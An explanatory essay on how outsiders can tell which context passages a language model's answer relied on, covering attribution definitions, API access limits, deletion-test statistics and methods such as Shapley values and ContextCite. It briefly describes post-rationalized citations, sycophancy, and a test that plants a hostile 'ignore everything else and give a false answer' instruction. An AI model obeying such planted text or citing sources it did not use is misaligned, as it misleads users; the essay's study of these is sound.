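# Black-box language models: how far can one tell which evidence a correct answer relied on?

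## What does it mean for an answer to rely on a piece of evidence?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and on its context, the text it receives at the time of the question. Facts in an answer can come from either source. A model asked for the capital of Germany will usually answer "Berlin" without being given a document. Researchers call facts that a model can produce from its weights alone parametric knowledge. In a closed-book test, they ask a model a question without giving it any documents, to see whether it can still answer.

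Many products supply documents to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an external store, such as a company's policy pages, and puts what it finds into the context before the model answers. A passage is any piece of that context, whether a single sentence or a whole document, that somebody could remove or change without altering the rest.

People who want to know where an answer came from often cannot see the model's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, submit them and analyse the outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, defines it as having only the inputs, the outputs and externally observable behaviour. The difference matters because finding out what the model answers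 when a passage is missing requires sending it new inputs, which someone who holds only a log of old conversations cannot do.

### The mayor and the bridge

Take an invented case. A user asks, "Who was mayor when the bridge opened?", and the context holds four passages:

- A, a newspaper history, gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened.
- B, an engineering survey, gives the same year.
- C lists the town's mayors with their terms: Lund from 1930 to 1936, Berg from 1936 to 1941, Holm from 1941 to 1949.
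- D describes the harvest festival and has no bearing on the question.

The model correctly answers "Lund". Deriving that answer from the passages requires two facts: the year of the opening and the name of the mayor that year. Only C gives the name, while A and B each give the year.

Duplication of this sort is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two collections of test questions about long documents. In 19.5% of the questions from one collection and 28% from the other, a needed fact also appeared outside the passages that the collection's makers had marked as evidence. A language model identified these copies. Two people rechecked 60 of the questions and found that most of the model's errors were missed copies, so the true rates are probably higher.

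Someone who claims that the model "relied on C" may have any of four things in mind:

- C supports the answer. Its content backs "Lund", whatever the model did with it. (Strictly, C does this only together with A or B, because a list of mayors does not tell anyone when a bridge opened.)
- C was necessary. Without it the model would have answered differently.
- C was sufficient with certain others. With only A and C in the context, the model still answers "Lund".
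- C took part in the process that produced the answer. The computation that ended in "Lund" drew on what C contains.

Let f(S) be the model's answer when the context contains the question and the passages in the set S, and assume the model always gives the same answer to the same text. C is necessary if f({A, B, C, D}) is "Lund" and f({A, B, D}) is not. The set {A, C} is sufficient if f({A, C}) is "Lund". It is a minimal sufficient set if, in addition, removing either passage changes the answer.

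For a model that knows nothing about the town and combines the passages properly, {A, C} and {B, C} are both minimal sufficient sets. A belongs to one of them but is not necessary, because B also supplies the year. If B is removed, A becomes necessary, so whether a passage is necessary depends on what else is in the context. Yuan and colleagues distinguish two tests. Removing A alone tests whether A is necessary, and removing both A and B tests whether the answer depends on the opening year appearing anywhere in the text. Neither test shows which of the two passages the model took the year from.

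### How the four claims come apart

The model could have arrived at "Lund" in several ways, and the four claims about C fare differently under each.

| How the model reached "Lund" | Does C, with A or B, support the answer? | Was C necessary? | Minimal sufficient sets | Did C take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It took the year from A or B and the name from C | Yes | Yes | {A, C} and {B, C} | Yes |
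| It took the first name in C and ignored the year | Yes | Yes | {C} | Yes |
| It produced the answer from its weights and ignored the passages | Yes | No | The empty set | No |
| It used the passages, but its weights would have supplied the answer without them | Yes | No | The empty set | Yes |

Support holds in every row because it depends only on the passages and the answer, not on how the model produced the answer.

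The model that takes the first name in C is using a shortcut that happens to work. C is enough to make this model produce "Lund", but without A and B it doesn't show that "Lund" is right. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes the same gap as a problem for retrieval, where a passage can name the right people, places and events and still lack the one fact or connection needed to answer the question.

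In the last two rows the model answers "Lund" whichever passages are deleted, yet C took part in one case and not in the other. Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's theory, which starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference, in that its effect would usually have been absent without it. Lewis saw that this idea was incomplete. For example, two assassins might aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, who would have fired, holds back on seeing the first pull the trigger. The dictator would have died either way, but the assassin who fired plainly caused the death. Similarly, in the table's last row the model gets its answer from the passages, though it would have produced the same answer from its weights if the passages had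 been deleted.

A different problem arises if the model drew the year from both A and B at once, because neither passage was then a backup for the other. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought that people have no clear judgement about them. So "was it A or B?" may have no definite answer, even for someone who can see inside the model.

People, like the model that ignores good passages, can have good evidence without relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses the difference between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. In Keith Lehrer's well-known example, a lawyer has a complicated argument that his client is innocent of a murder, and recognises that it shows this, but only his faith in fortune-telling cards is strong enough to make him believe it. Lehrer argued that the lawyer's belief could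 still be justified. Alvin Goldman found that unconvincing if the cards alone had caused the belief. Their dispute depends on the possibility that the lawyer could have a sound argument for his belief without holding the belief because of it.

"Took part" also needs care. The same article repeats Alvin Plantinga's story of a man who sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not evidence for it. Similarly, if D were in Norwegian, it might make the model reply in Norwegian. D would then have changed the output without serving as evidence about who was mayor. Philosophers have proposed several ways to rule out such stray causes but have not agreed on one.

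### What caused the answer and what supports it

The main distinction here is between corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output, and contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two separate fields were using the word "attribution" for these different things.

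Their corroborative test takes a piece of the output and a source, and returns 1 if the source backs the piece and 0 if it does not. The standard for backing varies. Under exact match, the words of the output must appear in the source, so C passes because it contains the name "Lund". Under textual entailment, the output must follow logically from the source, so C fails on its own because it does not mention the bridge, and it must be combined with A. Under either standard, the result does not depend on which model produced the answer.

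A contributive score, by contrast, is always specific to a particular model. Worledge and colleagues at first limited it to training data, and asked how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given source. An appendix extends the idea to text in the context by asking what the output would have been without the source. They also consider what should count as a different output, using an answer that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing the source changes this to "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same and the source gets no credit. If it changes to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the answer has lost information, so the source does get credit.

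*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this extension and names the task context attribution, which means scoring each part of the context by its importance to the response. It illustrates the value of contributive attribution with a model that misreads a passage and produces a false statement. A search for supporting text may find nothing, since nothing in the context supports the statement, but a contributive method should find the passage that the model misread.

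These definitions measure a source's contribution by what happens when it is absent. This tests whether the source was necessary, but the two assassins show that a cause need not be necessary. Researchers disagree about how to score such cases. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. In their example, a passage correctly explains that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. The model may already have that fact in its weights, so removing the passage changes little and the passage scores near zero. They count this as a failure, because software that discards low-scoring passages would throw away evidence that a person needs to verify the answer. The low score can also be read as correctly showing that the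 passage was not necessary, in which case the mistake is to conclude that it was irrelevant.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution often reaches the user as an explanation, such as a citation after a sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

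Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and they want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and inputs.

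Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply the idea to citations. In their example, a model gets the question about Germany's capital and a document that names Berlin. It could take the answer from the document and cite it. It could also have the answer in its weights, look for a document that agrees, and cite the same one, which they call post-rationalization. The user sees identical text in both cases. In the mayor example, either process could produce a citation to C after "Lund".

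Researchers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited source both supports the statement and influenced it, and they note that others use the word for support alone. If a model misreads C and then cites it, the citation is unfaithful by their definition but faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's, since C did shape the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's usage is safer for tracing evidence because it separates a source's influence on an answer from its support for that answer.

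### Why the source matters when the answer is right

A reader who opens A and C can confirm that Lund was mayor in 1932. For that one question, it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer, and someone who checks every answer could reasonably check only that the documents support it. Someone who treats the correct answer as a reason to trust the next one also needs to know how the model reached it.

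Suppose the user then asks who was mayor when the town hall burned down, and a new passage gives the year as 1938. A model that matches years to terms of office will answer "Berg", but one that takes the first name in C will answer "Lund" again. The user could not have foreseen this error from the model's reply to the bridge question.

Or suppose an archivist shows that the bridge really opened in 1937, and editors correct A and B, so the right answer is now "Berg". A model that draws on the passages will follow the correction, but one that answers from its weights will keep saying "Lund". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried a version of this by replacing facts in retrieved passages with false ones. They found that six fairly small open models kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that gave a clear result.

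The source of a wrong answer also determines how to fix it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes the Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a bereavement-fare rule that did not exist, for which the airline was held liable. If a false rule comes from a model's weights, rewriting the policy pages may do nothing, but if the model misread a page, clearer wording might be enough. In the paper's experiments, answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, though models that used the right source still made mistakes.

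## What can an outsider see and change through an interface?

To find out whether C was necessary for "Lund", someone has to send the model the same question without C. Developers usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a company's servers and get a reply. The company decides what information comes with the reply, which limits the tests an outsider can run.

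### Four levels of access

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. An outsider with text-only access sees only the chosen tokens. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of those tokens and of a few other likely ones. Fine-tuning access lets a customer continue the model's training with their own examples, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, record its internal activity and compute gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the output.

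| Access | Methods it permits | Methods it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Deleting or changing passages and comparing replies; closed-book tests; asking the model what it used | Measuring the answer's probability directly; anything that needs gradients, internal activity or further training |
| Text with token probabilities | The same tests, with a measure of how likely each token was | Gradients, internal activity, further training |
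| Fine-tuning through the interface | Training an invented fact into the model, then checking whether a test can tell it from a fact in a passage | Gradients and internal activity |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus gradients and recording or editing internal activity | Looking up which documents the model trained on |

Probabilities can reveal effects that don't show in the text. Suppose that deleting A lowers the probability of "Lund" from 95% to 70%. An outsider who sees the probabilities learns this from two calls. Someone who sees only the text would get "Lund" from both calls about two-thirds of the time, and might then conclude that A made no difference.

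*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) ranks access to a model's full weights above access to token probabilities, and token probabilities above plain text. Fine-tuning is harder to rank, and the paper places it only somewhere between text and weights. A company could offer fine-tuning without showing any probabilities. Results from fine-tuning also describe the altered model, which may use documents differently from the original.

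Even access to a model's full weights does not include a list of its training documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes access to training data, source code and a developer's internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access. For companies that fear leaks, it proposes letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights.

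### Probabilities and reasoning in OpenAI's interface

Interfaces change often, and newer models can give outsiders less information and control. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers from late 2026, developers must switch this reasoning off to get token probabilities or to set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. They cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in the guide, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither option is available for those models.

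Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but if the product they are investigating runs with reasoning on, they would be testing a different configuration. Probabilities would also be less informative with reasoning on, because once the reasoning has reached "Lund", the probability of writing "Lund" is close to 100%, even if a second run would have reached "Berg".

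OpenAI also withholds the model's raw reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (mid-2026), developers can request a summary of the reasoning and see how many tokens it took, but they can't see the full text. The interface can also return an encrypted copy for developers to send back with their next request, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Even the full text might not reveal which evidence the model used, because written reasoning may not match the process behind the answer.

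### Replies that change by themselves

The definitions of "necessary" and "sufficient" in the mayor example assumed that the model always gives the same answer to the same text. A hosted model may not, so an investigator has to compare how often it answers "Lund" with and without a passage.

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a partial remedy, the seed, which is a number that a developer sends with a request so that repeating the request repeats the same random choices. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only "mostly" consistent replies, and OpenAI now marks the page as archived. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, complains that the newer interface has no seed and that the seed is deprecated in the older one. Microsoft hosts OpenAI models for its own customers, and its *Learn how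 to use reproducible output (preview)* warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported server configuration both matched.

The reply includes a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the system configuration. OpenAI (2023) explained that this configuration covers the weights, the infrastructure and other settings, and that infrastructure updates might change it a few times a year. So a developer could get different answers in March and June without having changed anything.

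Fixed model versions help with part of this. OpenAI lists dated versions, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", alongside undated names. An undated name may be only an alias. According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". Companies also retire models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat the test. For example, OpenAI announced a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for "gpt-5.2-chat-latest".

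Some changes reach developers without explanation. In a forum thread titled *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user reported that one type of reasoning summary had started coming back empty, and another participant reproduced the fault on three models. An investigator can reduce the effect of such changes on a comparison by alternating runs with and without the passage. If someone runs all the full prompts on Monday and all the shortened ones on Friday, a change to the model on Wednesday could look like the effect of deleting the passage.

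### Instructions and documents out of sight

An outsider who uses a finished product, such as an airline's chatbot, usually sees only part of the context. The company may have put its own instructions before the user's question, and in OpenAI's interface the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's. If the hidden text stays the same, comparing replies with and without a passage is still informative. A closed-book test, which sends the question without documents, is more vulnerable because the hidden instructions may contain the answer. In that case the model will still reply correctly, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that the answer came from the weights.

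Filters cause a similar problem. If a reply disappears after someone edits a passage, the model may have relied on the passage, or the edit may have triggered a filter. OpenAI warns that automatic checks for cyber and biological misuse may block legitimate requests to GPT-5.6 models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that an outsider cannot test the filter and the model separately.

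Built-in search hides the documents themselves. OpenAI's *Web search* says that developers get the addresses of cited pages, usually the search terms, and, on request, the address of every page the model consulted. It does not describe any way to get the text that the search put into the context. OpenAI's interface reference lists an option called "web_search_call.results" but does not explain it. For searches of a customer's own files, by contrast, the reference says that the interface can return the retrieved text.

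An address is less useful than the text itself because the page may have changed since the model read it, and the address doesn't show which part of a long page reached the model. Developers can block up to 100 websites, which allows a crude deletion test, but the search may replace a blocked page with another that contains the same fact. They could instead turn search off, download the pages and paste them into the prompt. That gives them full control over the passages, but it tests a different set-up from the one that produced the original answer.

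It can even be unclear whether a search took place. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a personal project, asked a small OpenAI search model, since retired, the same question about an unchanging fact three times and reported that it skipped the search twice. According to OpenAI's documentation, such models always search first. The interface returned no record of individual searches, so the replies alone could not show whether the model had searched, and three runs by one person are weak evidence.

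### How many repeats does a deletion test need?

Suppose the full prompt about the mayor gives "Lund" in nine of ten runs. An investigator deletes A, runs the prompt once and gets "Berg". This is very weak evidence that the deletion changed the answer, because the model gives a wrong answer in one run out of ten even with A in the prompt.

Ten runs are too few to show how unlikely two wrong answers in a row would be. Nine successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 56% to 99.7%. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of two wrong answers in a row would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, but if it were 56%, they would occur about one time in five.

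An outsider therefore needs to run both versions of the prompt repeatedly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of counts, gives the chance of seeing a drop at least as large as the observed one if the deletion made no difference. With ten runs of each version, that chance is 29% for a drop from nine right answers to seven, 7% for a drop to five, and about 3% for a drop to four. Of these, only the drop to four is below the customary 5% threshold.

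Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. The table shows roughly how many runs of each version the investigator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. It assumes that the full prompt succeeds 90% of the time and that the investigator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| True success rate after the deletion | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 70% | 60 |
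| 80% | 175 |

Cen and Alur propose treating all audits as hypothesis tests of this kind. The auditor starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough, so the choice of presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. They illustrate this with a New York City law that requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software but does not specify the presumption. If auditors presume that the software is fair, an employer has a reason to hand over as little data as possible.

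In a deletion test, investigators usually presume that the passage makes no difference. With only a few runs, nearly every passage will appear to make none, even if some do have an effect. To argue that a passage is unnecessary, the investigator should instead assume that deleting it lowers the success rate by at least, say, ten percentage points, and look for evidence against that. If the deletion in fact has no effect, it takes roughly 110 runs with the passage and 110 without it to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop that large.

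Costs rise quickly with longer contexts. Testing 20 passages one at a time, with 60 runs for each deletion and 60 for the full prompt, takes 1,260 calls. According to OpenAI, a single reply may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which customers pay for as output but cannot read. At 5,000 tokens per reply, testing one answer would use 6.3 million reasoning tokens. If none of the passages mattered, the test would still produce about one false alarm on average, because each of the 20 comparisons has a 5% risk of one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require more runs.

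Cen and Alur suggest saving calls by choosing later queries based on earlier replies. An investigator could try every deletion a few times, then use most of the calls on the passages that seemed to matter. The second round's statistics should include only fresh runs, because passages may have looked important in the first round partly by luck, and counting those runs again would bias the result.

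### Are black-box audits enough?

These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about how much access auditors of AI systems should have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that companies should give auditors more than a text interface. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an audit's results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's replies to them without fixing the underlying problem. The paper is particularly critical of black-box explanations, because methods that change the input and watch the output often fail to identify which features caused a decision.

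One of its examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with a text interface can try many conversations with conservative and liberal users and find no difference in the replies, but the next conversation might still show one. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity could check it for any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than a set of similar replies, because the model would have no information about the user's politics to act on.

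Cen and Alur reply that black-box access is the minimum that any meaningful audit needs. They argue that neither the training data, the training procedure nor the design of a model before training determines how the finished system behaves, because the same data or design can lead to many different models. Querying the finished model tests what people will use, much as a crash test does for a car. Auditors can also try situations that have not yet come up, and keep the same test when the developer changes the model's design.

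The results of such audits may not match the system's behaviour in practice, because the same model name can refer to different models at different times and a finished product may add instructions and documents that the auditor never sees. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. They acknowledge part of the problem when they leave it to future work to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

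The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Access can be necessary without being sufficient, and Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions. The papers differ mainly on how often auditors need more than black-box access. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, since a test that works on many systems cannot be tailored to each one. That is reasonable for a law about hiring rates, which concerns outcomes over many applicants, but it helps less with a single answer about a mayor. Cen and Alur note that a hypothesis test might not reveal whether a model made a mistake in a specific case, and that access to its inner workings can be more informative there.

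Since both papers appeared, OpenAI has removed some information from its interface and added other kinds. In early 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gave token probabilities as its common example of partial access to a model's workings, but by late 2026 GPT-6 Astra no longer offered them. Developers can now get summaries of the reasoning and lists of the web pages consulted, which are useful leads but don't replace the underlying text and numbers. Outsiders who want more can study a model whose weights are public. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the full written reasoning of its open-weight models, which the company withholds for its hosted models. Investigators can examine an open-weight model as closely as they like, but the results may not hold for the hosted model that gave the answer in question.

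## How do deletion tests find the passages that change an answer?

Four passages can appear in 16 combinations, including the full context and the empty one, and 20 passages can appear in more than a million. An investigator who can't try them all has to choose which combinations to send to the model and how to turn the replies into a result for each passage. Researchers have developed several methods for this, and they give different results in the mayor example even when the model's behavior is perfectly predictable.

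Let v(S) be the model's score for its original answer when the context contains only the question and the passages in the set S. Here the original answer is "Lund", so v({A, C}) measures how strongly the model favours "Lund" given only passages A and C. Because v scores the original answer whether or not it is correct, a wrong answer can score as highly as a right one.

The worked example assumes a model that has no information about the town beyond the passages and combines them correctly. Then v(S) = 1 if S contains C and at least one of A and B, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

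### Turning a reply into a number

An outsider who can see token probabilities can use the probability of "Lund" as v(S). One who sees only text can run each version of the prompt several times and use the share of replies that name Lund. Longer answers are harder to score this way, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built a set of tools called MExGen that can handle this case. They use the word "scalarizer" for any function that turns a reply into a number. If the interface gives probabilities, their scalarizer is the average log probability of the tokens in the original reply:

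v(S) = (1/n) × [log p(token 1 | S) + log p(token 2 | S, token 1) + … + log p(token n | S, all earlier tokens)]

If the interface gives only text, they send the shortened prompt, collect the new reply and compare it with the original. They tried several comparisons:

- Embedding similarity converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
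- BERTScore matches the words of the two replies according to their meaning in context.
- BARTScore uses a second language model and measures how likely it would be to produce the original reply from the new one. A close variant uses a model trained to write summaries.
- Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and measures how strongly the new reply follows from the original.

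The method used to compare answers can change the result. "The mayor was Berg" has almost the same words as "The mayor was Lund", so a similarity measure may give the pair a high score even though the answer has changed. Log NLI should detect that contradiction, but it can miss lost detail because a vaguer statement still follows from an exact one, as in Worledge and colleagues' example of the moon's diameter.

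Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how well the scalarizers agree by using each one to rank the parts of news articles that a small model had summarised. The rankings from the text-only scalarizers correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95, but with the ranking from log probabilities at only 0.43 to 0.58. They recommend using log probabilities where an interface offers them, and found that BERTScore was the closest substitute. For a short factual answer, checking directly whether the reply names Lund avoids most of this problem.

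### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method deletes each passage in turn. If N is the set of all the passages, the leave-one-out score of passage i is:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Deleting C takes v from 1 to 0, so C scores 1. Deleting A leaves B and C, which are enough for "Lund", so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason, and D scores 0 because it is irrelevant.

These scores correctly show which single deletions would change the answer, but they don't show that the year matters, because when either A or B is deleted, the other still supplies it. Software that discarded every passage with a score of 0 would remove both A and B, along with the passage about the harvest festival, and the model could then no longer work out who was mayor.

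### Averaging over orders of arrival

One way to give A and B some credit is to measure their effect in smaller contexts as well as the full one. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, does this by adding the passages to an empty context one at a time. Each passage gets credit for the change in v when it arrives, and its score is the average over every possible order:

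score(i) = average over all orders of [v(passages before i, together with i) − v(passages before i)]

Adding D never changes anything, so only the order of the other three passages matters, and there are six possible orders. The answer becomes "Lund" when C is added in four of them (A-B-C, A-C-B, B-A-C and B-C-A), when A is added in C-A-B, and when B is added in C-B-A. C therefore scores 4/6, or 2/3, while A and B score 1/6 each. The scores always add up to the difference between v with all the passages and v with none, which is 1 here.

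*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) adapts Shapley values to models that write free text. The usual calculation for a classifier starts from a fixed list of possible outputs, but a language model could write almost anything. The method therefore treats passages as voters and answers as candidates, and adds new candidates as the model produces them. In the paper's example, a user asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Removing the document about Wilhelm Röntgen makes the model more likely to name another laureate, such as Marie Curie, and the method can then score how much the passages contributed to that answer too.

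They also reduced the computing time by scoring whole passages first, then the sentences of the influential passages, then the words of the influential sentences. They saved more time by guessing each new reply from earlier ones and having the model check the guess in a single step. On the large model T5-XXL, scoring a prompt word by word took 20.3 hours with ordinary Shapley sampling and 1.1 hours with both improvements. On the smaller T5-large, the time fell from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes. They report that using the scores to choose passages raised accuracy on open-ended questions by 5 to 10 percentage points.

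The guess-and-check step requires control over how the model runs, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. They can still estimate Shapley values from the model's text output by deleting the passages one at a time in a random sample of orders. With 20 passages, each order takes up to 19 new prompts.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many passages at once and uses statistics to separate their effects. It has four steps:

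1. Flip a coin for each passage to decide whether to keep it, and repeat this to get a few dozen random contexts.
2. Measure the probability v(S) of the original response in each context.
3. Convert each probability to the logit scale, log(v / (1 − v)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a straight-line fit better.
4. Find the baseline b and the weights w that best predict these values as b plus the weights of the passages present. The weights are the scores.

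The fit also penalizes the total size of the weights. This technique, called LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero and lets the method score more passages than it has test results. LASSO works only if few passages matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether this was true by deleting single sentences and counting those that changed a statement's probability at least twofold. In 95% of cases, the count was at most 6 for question answering and 11 for summaries, though some contexts had hundreds of sentences.

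The mayor example is small enough to use all 16 contexts, with equal weight on each. On the raw scale and without the penalty, the best fit is:

predicted v = −1/4 + 3/4 (if C is present) + 1/4 (if A is present) + 1/4 (if B is present)

C scores 3/4 because it makes a difference whenever at least one of A and B is present, which happens in three cases out of four. A and B each score 1/4 because each makes a difference only when C is present and the other is absent. ContextCite's scores would be on a logit scale. If v were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, the scores before the penalty would be about 6.9 for C and 2.3 for each of A and B.

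The formula gives sensible averages but predicts some individual deletions badly. It predicts that v falls to 3/4 if A is deleted, but v stays at 1. If A and B are both deleted, it predicts 1/2, but v falls to 0. A sum of fixed weights can't represent two passages that can substitute for each other, because it gives A the same effect whether or not B is there.

Adding up the separate effects of deleting each sentence sometimes gives a good estimate of the effect of deleting them together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in Antarctica in January, with a context of 98 sentences. After 32 random deletions, the two highest-scoring sentences scored 58.1 and 33.9, and the next scored 3.06. Deleting both of the top sentences had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, because each supplied a different part of the reply.

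The main test of ContextCite used two small open models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. It deleted the one, three or five sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the response's probability fell. With only 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat a text-similarity measure, leave-one-out and two methods that need the model's weights. Leave-one-out needs a call for every sentence, and articles in one of the collections averaged 166 sentences.

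ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response in each new context. An interface that shows probabilities only for the tokens a model has just written may not provide this, because the model may write a different response. With text-only access, an investigator could instead use the share of runs that give the original answer, but that takes several calls for each context.

### What the scores mean

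| Method | A | B | C | D | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The effect of deleting the passage from the full context |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | The average effect of adding the passage when passages arrive in random order |
| Linear fit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | The average effect of the passage when a coin flip decides whether each other passage is present |

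All three methods average the difference that a passage makes to v across different contexts, so changing the mix of contexts changes the scores. Enouen and colleagues tried keeping each passage with a probability of 10% as well as 50%, to study smaller sets of documents. In the mayor example, a probability of 10% gives C a score of 0.19 and A and B 0.09 each, so C appears about twice as important as A. At 90%, C gets 0.99 and A and B still get 0.09, so C appears 11 times as important. As the probability approaches 100%, the scores approach those of leave-one-out.

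None of these ratios measures how much of the answer the model took from A. A model that takes the year from A, and uses B only if A is missing, would get the same scores as one that does the reverse.

More elaborate methods often rank passages only slightly better than leave-one-out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared leave-one-out with a Shapley variant, L-SHAP, and with C-LIME, a linear fit that deletes only a few parts of the text at a time. They removed the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. For Llama-3-8B answering questions about short paragraphs, L-SHAP scored 57.0, C-LIME 56.4, leave-one-out 54.9, and PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley tool, 38.5. The interface to Llama-3-8B returned only text, so the comparison applies to outsiders with the least access.

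A short paragraph probably states most facts only once, which favours leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would do worse on long documents like those Yuan and colleagues examined, where a needed fact sometimes appears more than once. These tests also judge deletion methods by making further deletions. A good result shows that a method predicts the effects of deletions, but it doesn't show which passage took part in producing the original answer.

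Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite where the cause was more clearly known, by planting a hostile instruction in the context, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. In over 95% of cases, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part. This is good evidence that it finds a strong influence when no other passage would have the same effect, but A and B are a harder case.

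### Searching for sets of passages

When either of two passages can replace the other, it is easier to describe them as a pair than to give each a separate score. In the mayor example, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. A minimal answer-changing set is a group of passages whose joint removal changes the answer, and putting any one of them back restores it. The example has two such sets, {C} and {A, B}.

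If adding passages to a sufficient set never changes the answer, every answer-changing set must contain at least one passage from each sufficient set, because otherwise deleting it would leave a whole sufficient set in place. Deleting {C} removes a passage that both sufficient sets share, while deleting {A, B} removes A from one and B from the other. A reader needs a sufficient set to verify "Lund" and an answer-changing set to see which deletions would overturn it.

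Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, built a tool that searches for sets of passages whose deletion changes the answer. It deletes single passages, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on, until the answer changes or it reaches a limit on the number of tests. Within each size, it starts with the passages that seem most relevant. Users can base that order on the search engine's relevance scores, which an outsider may have, or on the model's internal attention values, which require access to the model.

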